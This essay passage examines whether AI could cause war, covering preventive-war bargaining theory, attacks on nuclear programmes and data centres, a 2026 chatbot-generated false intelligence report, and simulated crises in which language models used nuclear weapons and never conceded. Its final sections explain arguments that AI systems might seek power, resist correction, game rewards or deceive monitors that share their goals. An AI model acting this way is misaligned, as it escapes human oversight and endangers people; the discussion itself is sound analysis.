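The speed of the decline matters more than its total size. If the declining state's chance of winning a war falls by five percentage points a year, the rising state can always concede enough to avoid one. After eight years, that chance has dropped from 60 percent to 20 percent without any fighting. If the whole drop came in a single year, the declining state would attack at once.

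The threshold depends on which state benefits from avoiding a war. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes every offer and so keeps all the savings from peace. In Powell's, the declining state makes the offers and keeps those savings, which gives it more reason to wait. If a war destroys a fifth of the province's income and the other numbers stay the same, the declining state in Powell's version fights only if p2 is below about 0.28. A power shift would have to cut its chance of winning by about 32 points within a year, compared with about 7 in Fearon's version. Real governments can't measure these odds nearly so well, but the example shows that states can bargain over gradual changes in power but not abrupt ones.

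A rising state can also make itself safer by giving away some of its new strength. Under an old practice of European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains as well. Fearon interprets this practice as a way to reduce the rivals' reason to attack.

### When war costs more than it could win

High costs can remove the motive for war. With c = 0.6, fighting is worth nothing to a state that has a 0.6 chance of winning, so it would do just as well to give up the province. If c is above 1, even certain victory wouldn't justify the war, because it would cost more than the province is worth. The inequality above stops applying once c is larger than p2, because a state can always yield and get zero rather than fight at a loss. A large nuclear war would cost either side far more than any province is worth, which is why nuclear weapons protect even weak states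 so well.

Leaders again have a motive to attack if they think that yielding would be about as bad as fighting. Suppose a war would do damage equal to 1.5 times the value of the disputed province. If leaders believe that their country's independence is also at stake, and value it at nine times as much as the province, the total stake is ten times the province's value and the same damage is only 15% of it. But they must also expect their country to survive the war, since a war that destroys the country can't save its independence. An attack on a nuclear power is therefore most tempting when the attacker expects the war to stay small.

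Powell describes another reason a state might choose war, even without any shift in power. It may have to spend heavily on weapons indefinitely to deter its rival, and may prefer a single war that removes the threat. An endless AI race could tempt a government in the same way if it thought it could end the race by force. Powell also models a ruling faction that chooses war because victory would help it stay in power, although the country as a whole would do better with a settlement.

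### What history shows about preventive war

An article in Military Strategy Magazine traces the impulse to wage preventive war back at least to the Greek city-states. It identifies three recurring ingredients: shifting power, fear of the future, and strong voices warning of a terrible fate. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

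Fearon, who quotes Taylor, is more cautious about 1914. German leaders accepted a serious risk of war that year partly because Russia was growing stronger. Russia could have promised not to threaten Austria-Hungary's interests in the Balkans, but everyone knew a stronger Russia would be tempted to push harder there. Still, German leaders seem to have hoped Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fear of decline made them more willing to risk war, but other causes helped bring it about. The political scientist Jack Levy likewise argues that preventive motives seldom cause a war by themselves.

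A list of wars can't show how often power shifts pass peacefully. The United States overtook Britain as the world's largest economy in the late nineteenth century, and China overtook Japan as the second largest in 2010, without a war in either case. Both changes took decades, which fits what the worked example suggests about peaceful transitions. But the slow pace isn't the only possible explanation. In 2010 China had nuclear weapons and Japan didn't, so Japan had little to gain from a war however fast China grew.

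Nuclear programmes are a closer parallel to AI, because work at a few sites can change the balance of power within years and rivals can often see the change coming. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which somebody targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. Most came during wars already under way. The Allies repeatedly attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991.

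Outside such wars, the attacks were few and small. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and a Syrian reactor in 2007. Neither raid started a larger war. Fuhrmann wrote before June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Those attacks were part of a much more serious conflict, in which Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel.

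Governments have also planned attacks and then decided against them. In the early 1960s President Kennedy's government considered using tactical nuclear weapons against China's nuclear sites, or sending in Taiwanese saboteurs. It held back partly because the military consequences looked too severe, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute, partly for fear of international condemnation. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant, but the United States did not encourage the idea. In 1994 American officials were prepared to risk war over North Korea's programme, until the two countries reached an agreement.

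Many other nuclear programmes never came close to being attacked. The United States almost certainly would not have bombed Britain, its ally, to delay the British programme. Israel had poor relations with Algeria but did not attack its nuclear plants. Fuhrmann suggests this was partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. He finds that an attack is more likely when the two states have a history of violent conflict and when the state building the weapons is authoritarian. Every country whose programme was attacked before it had nuclear weapons was undemocratic, although several democracies considered building a bomb or built one.

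Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, tested such explanations statistically, using data on attacks and serious plans to attack from 1941 to 2000. Their coefficient for violent conflict between the two countries is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. If such conflict made no difference, a result this strong would occur about once in 200 times. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same figures, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test the theory on new cases.

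Fuhrmann and Kreps also conclude that fear of retaliation or condemnation does not deter states from attacking, and that states will accept substantial costs if the threat seems serious enough. This is hard to reconcile with the American decision on China or the Indian decision on Kahuta. One possible explanation is that the data set includes serious plans as well as attacks, so it may be better evidence of what makes governments want to attack than of what stops them at the last minute.

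The record for targets that already have nuclear weapons is more reassuring, though there are few cases. Some prominent Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, but neither country attacked. Iraq did fire missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 war, but they missed. An American attack on China's data centres, or a Chinese attack on America's, would have almost no precedent.

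### How likely an attack over AI is

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by two RAND researchers (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), applies this reasoning to AGI. After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They consider a state more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Their judgement rests on four variables, which Clark (2025) summarises in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research.

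Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage. The danger is greater still if leaders also expect change to be rapid and the first country to keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack. Easy theft of models would also reduce the incentive to attack, while an intelligence explosion would increase it.

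A state has little reason to bomb a rival's data centre if the rival can carry on elsewhere. If AGI requires enormous data centres, Burdette and Demelash suggest building more of them in separate places and hardening them, so that a project doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. The history of attacks on nuclear programmes supports this advice. Iraq and Syria each had one crucial facility when Israel attacked, but Fuhrmann lists six in Iran that an attacker would probably have had to destroy. AI may be even harder to stop by bombing than a nuclear programme, because copies of a model can survive in other places and surviving researchers keep their knowledge.

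The worst harm that the United States or China could bring on itself by attacking the other is a nuclear war. Targets that are harder to destroy make an attack more harmful to the attacker as well as less likely to succeed. Leaders would expect less harm from attacking if they came to believe that they could keep the fighting limited, or could do enough damage with a cyberattack that the victim couldn't trace.

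**Whether conflict seems inevitable.** A government has more reason to attack if it expects the rival to start a war or make extreme demands once it is stronger. The statistical finding about past violence suggests that this expectation matters a great deal. A crisis over Taiwan would strengthen it, while successful diplomacy would weaken it. CNAS reports that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

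A country with a monopoly on AGI would be the more likely attacker, even though it is ahead, because its advantage will shrink when its rival gets AGI too. This makes it the declining state in Fearon's sense. It also knows from experience what AGI can do, and it may have new weapons that make it expect fewer losses from an attack. The United States had a similar motive when it alone had the atomic bomb, from 1945 to 1949, but it did not attack the Soviet Union. AGI might give its owner more confidence than a small stock of atomic bombs gave the United States, but this is a guess, because nobody has yet used AGI in this way.

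### The case for a significant risk

The commitment problem is worst if superintelligence gives one country a decisive strategic advantage. Governments that break treaties usually lose trade, allies and trust, but a country with such an advantage could ignore these losses and break the promises it had made earlier. Its rivals might be happy to let it build superintelligence if it could guarantee to leave them alone and share the resulting wealth, which would be far better for them than a nuclear war. But nobody could enforce that guarantee. In the worked example, such an advantage makes p2 fall almost to zero, quickly and permanently. Someone who thinks the first country to build superintelligence would probably gain this advantage therefore has a strong argument that the risk of war is significant.

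Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, starting from two assumptions held by people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, namely that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. A Chinese or Russian government that accepted those assumptions would see an American project as a threat to its country's existence. It would not want a full nuclear war, but it might judge that it could keep a limited attack from escalating. It could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories. It would have to act before the superintelligence existed, because by definition nobody could deter a country with a decisive advantage.

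According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could race without a significant risk of war between great powers only under one of three conditions:

- Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean. In that case they aren't racing, and the United States has lost its main reason to race.
- It hides its progress. This is unlikely to work, because rivals can watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers, and can also use spies.
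- China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning the race to make an attack not worth the risk. That requires a very close race, in which neither side can spare time for safety.

China has less reason to attack if it can steal American models, but theft also reduces what the United States gains from racing. If the United States makes theft impossible, China may see force as its only option. Tight security would probably also mean concentrating the work in one place, which would make it a better target.

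Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about real governments, since the players risk nothing and the game's designers decide what AI can do. But it shows that people who accept the premise about a decisive advantage readily think of attacking.

These arguments are compatible with Burdette and Demelash's conclusion. Katzke and Futerman ask what governments would do if superintelligence brought a decisive advantage and everyone knew it, while Burdette and Demelash also consider cases in which it doesn't, or in which leaders have doubts. Burdette and Demelash accept, in a passage Clark quotes, that leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they expected to lose power decisively and irreversibly to enemies bent on their destruction, and also thought they could use force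 without starting a general war. The disagreement is about how likely leaders are to believe all of this at once. Fearon's doubts about disarming strikes give leaders a reason not to expect a decisive loss of power, at least if their nuclear forces are well hidden.

American analysts have begun to discuss such attacks in public. CNAS recommends an exercise covering military strikes on Chinese data centres, possibly before China had developed AGI. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, said agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures, and acknowledged that strikes might lead to general war. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incidents monitor, records wide criticism of the idea as reckless. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, hope the threat of sabotage could deter governments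 from racing at all.

In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Like most attacks on nuclear plants, these attacks were part of a wider conflict, so they are better evidence of how exposed data centres are than of whether a country would start a war to destroy them.

### What leaders believe about superintelligence

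Preventive war depends on what leaders believe, so leaders who underestimate their state's coming decline may keep the peace by mistake. Suppose that in the worked example the declining state's real chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.3 next year, but its leaders expect it to fall only to 0.58. They accept a modest payment and don't attack. A year later their state is much weaker and has to accept whatever the rising state offers, which leaves it open to domination.

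This makes preventive war different from wars that start because governments misjudge each other. Better information should help prevent those wars, but it can make a preventive war more likely if the coming shift in power is real. Powell sees a similar pattern in the 1930s, when Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure how much he wanted, and became readier to fight as it grew more certain that it could never satisfy him.

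Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Convincing leaders that AGI will transform the world may make an attack more likely, but staying quiet would leave them unprepared for a technology that could threaten their countries in other ways. Keeping leaders ignorant is also an unreliable way to keep the peace, because they may learn the truth suddenly. A government that had doubted superintelligence for years and then saw that a rival was months away from it would have little time to negotiate and might think it had only one chance to act.

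The belief currently seems stronger in the United States than in China. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a larger share of influential people in China seem to doubt that making language models bigger will lead to superintelligence. If so, China is less likely to attack an American project for now. The same difference makes an American attack relatively more likely, since the United States takes AGI most seriously and, as the leader, would have a monopoly to protect.

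Chinese scepticism may not last. IAPS expects China to follow American AI closely, and doubts that American companies and agencies can keep their technical progress secret from Chinese spies. If American systems began to cause the kind of power shift described in these arguments, Chinese leaders would probably find out before it was complete, while they could still attack.

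## War through misjudgement

A preventive war starts when a government expects a rival to grow stronger and fights to stop it. Governments can also fight because they misjudge who is stronger today, or because they believe something false during a crisis.

### When both sides expect to win

In the earlier example, two countries dispute land worth 100 to each, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each. Suppose each thinks its own military AI is better and puts its own chance of winning at 75 per cent. Each then expects 75 − 20 = 55 from a war and won't accept less in a deal. The two demands add up to 110, which is more than the land is worth, so no division satisfies both. At least one country must be wrong about the odds, and they may not find out which until they fight.

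Modest overconfidence isn't enough. If each country put its chances at 60 per cent, each would settle for 40, and they would still have 20 left to share out. Let pA and pB be the two countries' estimates of their own chances, and cA and cB the costs of war to each as a share of the land's value. No deal satisfies both when

pA + pB − 1 > cA + cB.

The left-hand side is the amount by which the two countries' hopes exceed what is possible, and it can never be more than 1. If a war would cost each country more than half of what the land is worth, the right-hand side is above 1, and overconfidence about winning alone cannot rule out a deal. For misjudgement to rule out a deal between two nuclear powers, they would therefore also have to underestimate what the war would cost, for instance because one of them believed that a cyberattack could disable the other's forces without provoking a nuclear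 reply.

The two countries could in principle compare evidence and correct their estimates. Fearon argues that they often don't because each has a reason to bluff, since a weak country gains by looking strong. AI also makes honest proof harder. A country that has found a way into its rival's air defence network can prove it only by revealing the weakness, which the rival will then repair. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, add that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors assessing the strength of a country's military AI would have to look into its military and economic secrets.

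Sarah Kreps concludes in the same volume that the main danger lies in a long period before AGI, when governments don't know what their rivals have or intend. On this argument, a faster and more open race could be safer because it would give governments a shared understanding of the risks sooner. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed is dangerous because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also works only if governments notice when AGI has arrived. If it arrives gradually and in secret, a faster race only leaves them less time to resolve the same uncertainty, and racing gives countries more reason to keep secrets.

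### Less time, and more trust in machines

Armed forces adopt AI largely to act faster. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, the United States wants AI to speed up decisions about which targets to strike and which forces to move, and officials say the country must not fall behind an adversary such as China. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models at all classification levels.

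Speed leaves less time to discover that a warning is false. If one country can plan and launch an attack in an hour, its rival can't spend a day working out whether an attack is under way.

AI can also lead people to believe things they haven't checked. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* describes a unit of US Marines in the Pacific that used generative AI to go through thousands of foreign articles, images and videos. One captain used it to help write daily and weekly intelligence reports for commanders. The system was attractive because it worked far faster than human readers. But officers who use AI because there is too much to read can't check its summaries by reading everything themselves.

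Some false information will be deliberate. The Modern War Institute warns of a "catalytic" nuclear war, in which a third party manipulates what two nuclear powers see and read during a crisis until they fight each other. Fakes can do damage even when nobody believes them, because leaders who have learned to doubt everything may dismiss a true report that would have calmed a crisis. According to Defense One (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said in August that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information.

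### The Chinese ship

The best-known military error involving AI came from Bradley's own command in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. CNN revealed it on 18 September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, written for the shipping news site gCaptain, describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. US forces began preparing to intercept the ship.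 Before the forces reached the ship, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and called off the operation. The ship sailed on, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Commanders who receive a report in the usual format assume that a trained person has weighed the sources. That assumption used to be reasonable because writing such a report took work, but a chatbot can produce the same format without that work.

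The story rests on four people whom CNN did not name. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command, which is responsible for US forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either. Other news outlets repeated CNN's account, so their articles do not independently confirm it.

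There is even less evidence of Beijing's view. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts but no officials. One of them, Shen Yi of Fudan University, calls for ways to stop technical failures from turning into security crises, and says these need not involve sharing algorithms or military models.

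CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A better tool might have prevented the error if the chatbot was a cheap public one, but the problem is harder to fix if the government had built the system for intelligence work.

Nobody can say how close the incident came to war either. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one of the four sources. A war would have required the boarding to go ahead, somebody to use force, and both governments to escalate further instead of settling the matter. The Maritime Executive makes the much more modest claim that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident.

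An older case supports the modest version. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a standoff at sea that lasted weeks, an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none of the chemicals. China was furious, but the two countries did not come close to war. A boarding by armed troops in the middle of a war with Iran would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection in port. Still, the case shows that intelligence services could make this kind of mistake long before chatbots. AI adds to the danger if it makes such mistakes more frequent or harder to catch. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the US armed forces have no common standard for catching them, but they gave no figures showing whether the errors are becoming more common.

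### Whose case is it?

The incident fits neither view well. The chatbot had no aim of its own, hid nothing, and didn't resist when officials overruled it. By the loss-of-control view's own definitions, it was an unreliable tool that its users could correct, and did. A supporter of that view could reply that people handed over a judgement they should have made themselves, and that if they hand over enough such judgements, they may eventually be unable to take them back, which would be a gradual loss of control. But the spring incident was at most an early step towards that, since the officials who checked the report still had the skill and authority to stop the operation.

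Supporters of the power-shift view can agree with Biddle that people using AI are the more urgent worry, but the incident is poor evidence for their argument because it involved no change in the balance of power. The Americans wanted to stop a shipment that they believed was helping to build a nuclear weapon, but the shipment didn't exist. Their motive was close to one for preventive action, but the weapon they feared had nothing to do with AI.

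The power-shift view explains the background better. The American armed forces are adopting AI quickly partly because they fear that China will get ahead, and hurried adoption makes unchecked reports more likely. A more careful analyst would have prevented this false report. But if similar errors keep occurring in different offices, replacing one analyst won't make much difference, and the cause is structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test.

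So the case is best counted as a danger from human conflict that doesn't depend on power shifts. It supports the claim that people will misuse or over-trust AI in a crisis, but it is little evidence of whether they would attack a rival that was about to build AGI. It doesn't count against the loss-of-control view, because a chatbot's unintentional error about a cargo doesn't show what a far more capable system with its own goals would do. Still, the analyst could not have told from the text of the report alone whether the system had made a mistake or was trying to start a war.

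### Nuclear decisions

The usual safeguard against machine error is a promise to keep a "human in the loop", who must approve any use of force. A senior US official told Politico that the administration supports human control over nuclear weapons, according to Futurism. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, said that as far as he could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how AI should be used in nuclear command systems.

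The ship incident shows why the promise is only a partial safeguard. The analyst read the chatbot's answer, commanders read the report, and people gave the orders, so humans were involved at every stage. A rule about who may launch nuclear weapons doesn't control where the president's information comes from. Critics quoted by Futurism fear that officials could stumble into a nuclear war because of a flawed AI system's warning that it's unavoidable.

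Some governments might even want less human control. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, notes experimental work suggesting that a nuclear threat is more believable when an automated system would carry it out, because a frightened leader can't back down. That makes the threat better at deterring a real attack, but it also makes a false alarm much more dangerous, because no person would judge whether the warning was real. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles.

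AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI won't start a nuclear war any time soon and that fear of the idea has gone too far. It points out that worry about AI in nuclear decisions helped move the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic warning set by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the clock stood at 12 minutes. The Bulletin sets the clock by judgement rather than by measuring a probability, so the clock can't settle whether the fear is excessive.

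### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have tested how language models behave when they run a country in a crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early experiment in which five models went through a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a conflict. All five were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no pattern that would have let them predict it.

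Payne, who studies war at King's College London, ran a more elaborate tournament with three later models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In 21 games, the models played the leaders of two rival nuclear-armed superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew about it.

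Nuclear threats appeared in every game, and most players went on to use nuclear weapons.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages are less precise than they look, because each model played only 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself. Gemini's 7 per cent is one game and GPT-5.2's 14 per cent is two. In both of those GPT-5.2 games, an accident turned a lesser nuclear action into all-out war. A model deliberately chose all-out war only once in the tournament.

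In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every match against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three quarters of its matches. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different plots, so the time limit may not explain the whole change. But the result fits the worry about short decision times, since a side that expected to lose at the deadline had little reason to hold back.

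The models also misjudged each other in ways familiar from human crises. In one game, Claude was far ahead with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. Gemini twice noted GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out, and once wrote that the habit might mask preparations for a real strike, but both times it predicted restraint and lost.

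The list of actions included eight concessions, from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any of them in more than 300 turns. Losing models sometimes reduced the violence, but without offering the other side anything. This may be the most worrying result for real governments. They are more likely to use AI to advise a leader than to replace one, and an adviser that never suggests a compromise can push a leader towards war without recommending it.

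There are good reasons not to read the figures as forecasts. Payne gave the models roles based loosely on the Cold War, including a leader with a taste for risk, and the games rewarded winning. The nuclear strikes were simulated, and a model that recognises a game may play it as one. All three models now have much stronger successors, which may be more or less aggressive. The tournament had no human players for comparison. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and, according to Payne's summary, found the models significantly more aggressive. The models were very sensitive to how the scenario was described, so different wording might have produced a less aggressive result.

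### Could AI reduce misjudgement?

AI could also help governments judge each other more accurately. Kreps expects AGI to improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings. If both sides in the land dispute had a reliable estimate of the odds, they would stop demanding more than the land is worth.

Ordinary military forces may already be getting easier to track. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that MizarVision, a Chinese firm that analyses data such as satellite images and flight records, says it tracked American deployments in the Middle East before the 2026 conflict with Iran, and the build-up before the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. The firm doesn't disclose its data sources, and it has a commercial reason to advertise its successes. If such tracking works, a government is less likely to mistake an exercise for an invasion, but it can also use the tracking to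 aim missiles. Schuler reports that Anthropic stopped an actor linked to Iran who was using Claude to locate US naval forces from public information and compile material for targeting them.

Better tracking of ships and aircraft wouldn't show what a rival's newest model can do or what its leaders intend, which are the hardest things to know. Time pressure may also make predictions worse. In Payne's games, the models often predicted each other well when they had plenty of time, but made their worst mistakes near a deadline, when a good prediction mattered most.

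Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND give the most sceptical assessment of AI as a cause of war. One pathway in their article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, is that AI gives a state such large military or economic advantages that its leaders see new opportunities for aggression. Another is preventive war, driven by the commitment problem. They don't dismiss these pathways, but they doubt that AI will cause a major war, because they think decisions to go to war depend mainly on politics.

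That reasoning is stronger against war through misjudgement than against preventive war. A huge shift in power can give two governments a new reason to fight, whereas a false report about a cargo can do little unless they are already close to fighting. In calm times, officials have days to ask what is on the ship, and both governments have good reason to accept an apology. The false report in the spring was dangerous because it reached commanders who were at war and already looking for threats.

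## Why AI systems might take power themselves

The loss-of-control argument concerns AI systems that have their own aims and that people might be unable to stop. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set it out premise by premise in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers only systems that make and carry out plans to reach objectives, model the world well enough to represent the effects of gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion.

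1. Such systems will become possible and affordable to build.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that sometimes do, but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause enormous damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
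6. That loss would be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it would destroy most of what humanity's future could have been worth.

Many competing AI systems could leave people powerless, much as competing humans have left chimpanzees powerless. The argument therefore doesn't require a single AI that rules the world, and it doesn't require an intelligence explosion either.

Carlsmith treats each premise as uncertain, but Yudkowsky and Soares, in their 2025 book, draw the conclusion almost without qualification. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a similar case in *The Problem*, which Rob Bensinger wrote independently of the book. *The Problem* argues that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

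### What training leaves open

The rewards that developers use in training often capture only part of what they want. In an example from Carlsmith, developers wanted an AI to win a boat race and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to drive in circles and keep hitting the same blocks. People trained another system to grasp an object by rating its attempts, and it learned to hold its hand where it only looked like it was grasping the object.

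Better rewards wouldn't fully solve the problem. Suppose developers want an AI to reach the exit of a maze and reward it for exactly that, but a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The AI may learn to look for green arrows instead of the exit, and nobody would notice until it entered a maze with the arrow somewhere else. Human evolution offers a similar example. Natural selection favored passing on genes, but it produced people who like sex and status and who use contraception.

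A more intelligent system would better understand what its developers intended, but might not pursue it. If developers trained capable agents to obtain bananas in a world full of people, the agents might come to understand human wishes very well and satisfy them whenever this earned bananas, but their objective would still be to obtain bananas.

MIRI adds that tests can't settle whether a superintelligence would take power. You learn little about what someone would do with real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Likewise, testing a superintelligence when it has no chance to take over would reveal little about what it would do when it had one. The first time it had that chance, it could take over and leave people unable to run another test.

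The best evidence against this pessimism is that today's models mostly do what people ask. Even *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay by someone very worried about future systems, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who often criticises arguments for AI doom, thinks this evidence should count for more than theory. He also suggests that people could align a system about as capable as a human, use it to help align a slightly more capable one, and so on, so they may never have to align a superintelligence by themselves. Checking work is usually easier than producing it, so each system might be able to supervise the next.

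This plan depends on each generation reporting problems honestly and on its checks keeping up with what it checks. Computer security gives a reason for doubt, because new features keep creating security holes even after decades of repairs. Still, the maze example shows that training can instil the wrong goal, but not how often this will happen or how far the goal will be from the intended one. Even Carlsmith, a leading proponent of the argument, thinks technical work could solve the problem, and he describes how in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025).

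### Why different goals could lead to power

Most misaligned behaviour wouldn't threaten humanity. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. People in the other town might die, but engineers could fix the system. The AI would be far more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted the engineers.

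Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals have reasons to do some of the same things. A system is more likely to reach its goal if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, becomes more capable and acquires resources. It can have these reasons without fearing death or hating people. MIRI compares such a system to Stockfish, a chess program that captures pieces because this helps it win.

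In one experiment, OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, but they learned to seize ramps the seekers could have used and lock the ramps in place. The experiment is modest evidence, since the simulated world was very simple and the researchers weren't trying to discourage the behaviour.

Critics point out that few people devote their lives to gaining power. Carlsmith replies that this is partly because power is hard to get. Most people wouldn't spend their lives trying to build a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque. An AI that could gain power easily would face a choice more like collecting the cheque.

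Training may offer a better answer to the argument. If developers penalise every attempt to gain power that they see, the system might learn never to consider such plans, just as most people rarely consider murder. Carlsmith accepts that this may work. But murder would seldom help most people achieve their aims, whereas the AI would have to keep ignoring an option it could see was useful. Carlsmith lists instrumental convergence among the topics where his abstract concepts are most likely to mislead.

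Developers could also give AI systems only short-term objectives. A system whose objective covers only the next hour has little reason to pursue a plot that takes years. But companies and governments want AI to run factories and manage long projects. They could divide such work among narrow systems, with one proposing plans, another predicting profits and a third checking the law. The combination might still plan like a single agent, though, and having people check each step would slow the work down.

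### Are current failures bounded?

Boaz Barak gives a more specific reason for optimism in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026). He argues that current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that their failures stay related to the task they were given. A model may follow the letter of an instruction and miss its point, or finish the task by breaking rules the user took for granted. But models generally don't pretend to do one thing while secretly pursuing an unrelated long-term goal.

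Barak contrasts this with a scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. An AI called Sable manipulates its own training, copies itself out of its developer's computers and creates a virus. People desperate for a cure then give it computing power and physical resources. Barak finds another scenario, *AI 2027*, more realistic. In that one, each model helps to build and align its successor, until a deceptive model makes sure the next is even more misaligned. He can't rule this out but expects there would be warning signs.

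If misalignment is bounded, developers can use AI to supervise AI. They routinely ask one copy of a model to check another, and Barak says this works because each copy does the task in its own instructions. If each monitor missed a fifth of all violations and their mistakes were independent, three monitors would all miss a given violation less than 1 per cent of the time. But if the monitors shared a hidden goal with the model they were watching, even hundreds of them might report nothing.

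Barak also thinks that if capable models tended to scheme, there would probably be clearer signs by now. He points to an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, where even the summary of its reasoning filled 125 pages. The model could clearly carry out long plans. But he doesn't define bounded misalignment precisely or claim that it will last.

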